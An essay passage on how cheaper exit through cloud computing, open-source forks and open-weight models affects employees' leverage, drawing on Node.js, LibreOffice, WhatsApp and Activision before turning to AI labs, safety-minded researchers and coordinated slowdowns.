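Atari needed its designers, but Facebook could do without Acton because WhatsApp was a finished product, with more than a billion users, that other engineers could maintain. In January 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook had shelved its plan to sell ads in the app, for reasons it did not explain. A year later, new privacy terms sent millions of people to Signal and other competitors. WhatsApp postponed the deadline for accepting the terms by three months but did not withdraw them. In June 2025 it introduced ads in a part of the app separate from private chats.

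Acton did more for the privacy of WhatsApp's users as a manager than by leaving. WhatsApp took its largest step towards privacy in April 2016, while both founders still worked there, when it finished encrypting all its users' messages with technology from Marlinspike's team. After Acton left, his money helped to give dissatisfied users an alternative, which may have made Facebook more cautious.

### What cloud computing made cheaper

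Software companies became much cheaper to start in 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power by the hour. Until then, a new internet company had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) studied the effects of this drop in cost using data from 2002 to 2010. They compared start-ups that could use rented servers, such as social networks and online shops, with those that could not, such as biotechnology companies.

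Cloud computing made it cheaper to find out whether an idea worked, but not to run a large company. In the industries that benefited, the first round of funding fell by 20% on average, and investors nearly doubled the number of new companies they backed each year. Start-ups that lasted three years or more, however, had raised as much in total as before.

Ewens and colleagues checked whether the financial crisis or the arrival of smartphones could explain the results. Leaving out 2009 or companies making mobile apps made no material difference. They can't rule out every other change in those years, but few would have reduced the size of first funding rounds without affecting later ones.

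AI researchers who leave today are in a similar position. They can rent a few hundred chips for a month and test a new method on a small model, which may be enough to impress an investor. They will still need billions of dollars later, so their former employer can expect few of the many new companies to become serious competitors.

### Forking

Leaving is easiest in open-source software, where the licence lets anyone copy a program's code, change it and publish the result. When people use this right to continue a project separately, programmers call it a fork. Because people who leave can take a copy of the code, a fork removes most of the power to exclude others that Hart and Moore trace to ownership. The owner keeps the project's name and website but may lose contributors and users.

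Joyent, a cloud company, owned the name of Node.js, an open-source project that runs JavaScript programs on servers. By late 2014, the project had gone more than a year and a half without a major release. Several of its leading contributors had asked for independent governance, but the advisory board Joyent set up did not satisfy them. In December they forked the project as io.js, and they published version 1.0 about six weeks later.

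In February 2015 Joyent announced plans for an independent foundation. The io.js contributors voted to join it in May, and that September the two projects released a combined version, under rules much like those of io.js. This departure met all the conditions for successful coercion. The contributors had a clear demand and had already shown they could manage without Joyent. Several said they hoped to reunite, and Joyent could get them back by sharing control.

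Joyent was also under pressure from large companies that used Node.js, including IBM and Microsoft, which wanted a foundation. It had begun to make concessions before the fork, offering an advisory board in October. But it was only after the fork, four months later, that it offered a foundation, which was a much larger concession.

LibreOffice began in much the same way but ended differently. Oracle acquired OpenOffice.org, a free office suite, when it bought Sun Microsystems in early 2010. That September, contributors who doubted Oracle's commitment set up their own foundation and invited Oracle to join. Oracle refused and asked project council members who had joined the foundation to step down. LibreOffice had its first stable release in January 2011, and donors took about a week to give the €50,000 its founders needed to register the foundation.

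Oracle stopped selling its commercial version that April and handed the code to another non-profit, the Apache Software Foundation, in June. The contributors had kept the software in development but had not persuaded Oracle to share control of it. OpenOffice.org mattered little to Oracle's business, whereas Joyent's reputation depended largely on Node.js. The forks were about equally cheap, so the outcomes probably differed because Joyent had more to lose.

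Both forks are famous because they succeeded, but many others fail because too few contributors follow. Forking is also unusually easy for contributors. Many contributors to both projects were volunteers or worked for other companies, so they could leave the project without leaving their jobs.

### What an open-weight model lets people copy

An open-weight AI model looks equivalent to open-source code, since anyone can download and change it. Researchers who resigned together could start with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 or Thinking Machines' Inkling and have a working model on the first day. If the original model had cost $140 million and they trained it further with a thousandth of the original compute, they would spend $140,000.

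But a model's weights are the result of a training run, and the people who download them usually don't get the data or all the methods that produced them. A programmer can read source code to see why a program does something and change that line, while a researcher who has only the weights has billions of numbers and can change the model's behaviour only by training it again.

A fork of a program can also keep up with the original, because its programmers can copy later improvements into their own version. That rarely works between generations of AI models, because each new model replaces all the weights, and anyone who modified the old one has to repeat the work. If the developer stops publishing its models, those who depended on them need their own computing cluster to make further progress.

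Running an AI model also costs money. People run LibreOffice on their own computers, so a million more users cost its foundation little, but a company that serves an AI model to a million users has to pay for the chips that run it.

The biggest difference is that the laboratories whose staff might want to leave over safety mostly keep their best models closed. Someone who resigns from Anthropic cannot fork Claude and would have to use an older or weaker model that everyone else can fork too. Open weights therefore do little to strengthen a threat to found a rival at the frontier. They are more useful to people who leave the industry and want to study AI systems from outside, because open weights let them examine a capable model without an employer's permission.

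### Careless people can leave too

When starting a company is cheap, people with bad motives can do it as easily as people with good ones. Fairchild's eight founders soon hired an experienced general manager, Ed Baldwin, who taught them how to run a factory. Baldwin then left with a group of colleagues to start a competitor, taking the book of manufacturing recipes, which they eventually had to return. Moore learned from such losses and, according to Campbell and colleagues, made it extremely difficult for employees to do the same to Intel.

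Activision's success attracted imitators. Crane told Fleming that 30 companies sprang up in one six-month period, raised $2 million to $3 million each, hired programmers off the street and made millions of copies of bad games. When they went bankrupt, dealers sold off the stock at $5 a game, and by one estimate more than 20 million cartridges were on sale at that price one Christmas. Sales of good new games collapsed. Crane had an interest in blaming his competitors, and Atari had also flooded the market with its unsold games. But the imitators didn't need permission from anyone who cared about quality, and more careful companies lost sales because of them.

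Investors also supervised companies less once starting one took less money. After cloud computing arrived, according to Ewens and colleagues, funded founders were younger and less experienced, and their first investors were about 14% less likely to take a board seat. Investors preferred to put a little money into many companies and see which survived. This is a sensible way to find a good photo-sharing app, because a failure harms hardly anyone except the investors, but it would be a bad way to finance systems that could help someone make a biological weapon.

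Forking has the same drawback, because the freedom that let contributors continue an office program outside Oracle's control also lets users remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

When starting a rival company is cheap, every group of employees that can threaten to leave has more power over managers. Suppose ten researchers want three more months of testing, and ten equally valuable colleagues want to release the model now. If both groups could easily start a rival, managers would have more to fear from each, but no more reason to side with the cautious group. The cost of compute weakens both threats. It favours caution only if the impatient researchers would otherwise find it easier to raise money, which seems likely because they would have something to sell sooner.

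A joint slowdown would also be harder to arrange if anyone could build a frontier model. The AI companies discussing a slowdown in 2026 are few enough that their leaders can answer one another within hours. If thirty new laboratories opened every six months, each with a few million dollars and a product to launch, organizers would have to find them before asking them to wait.
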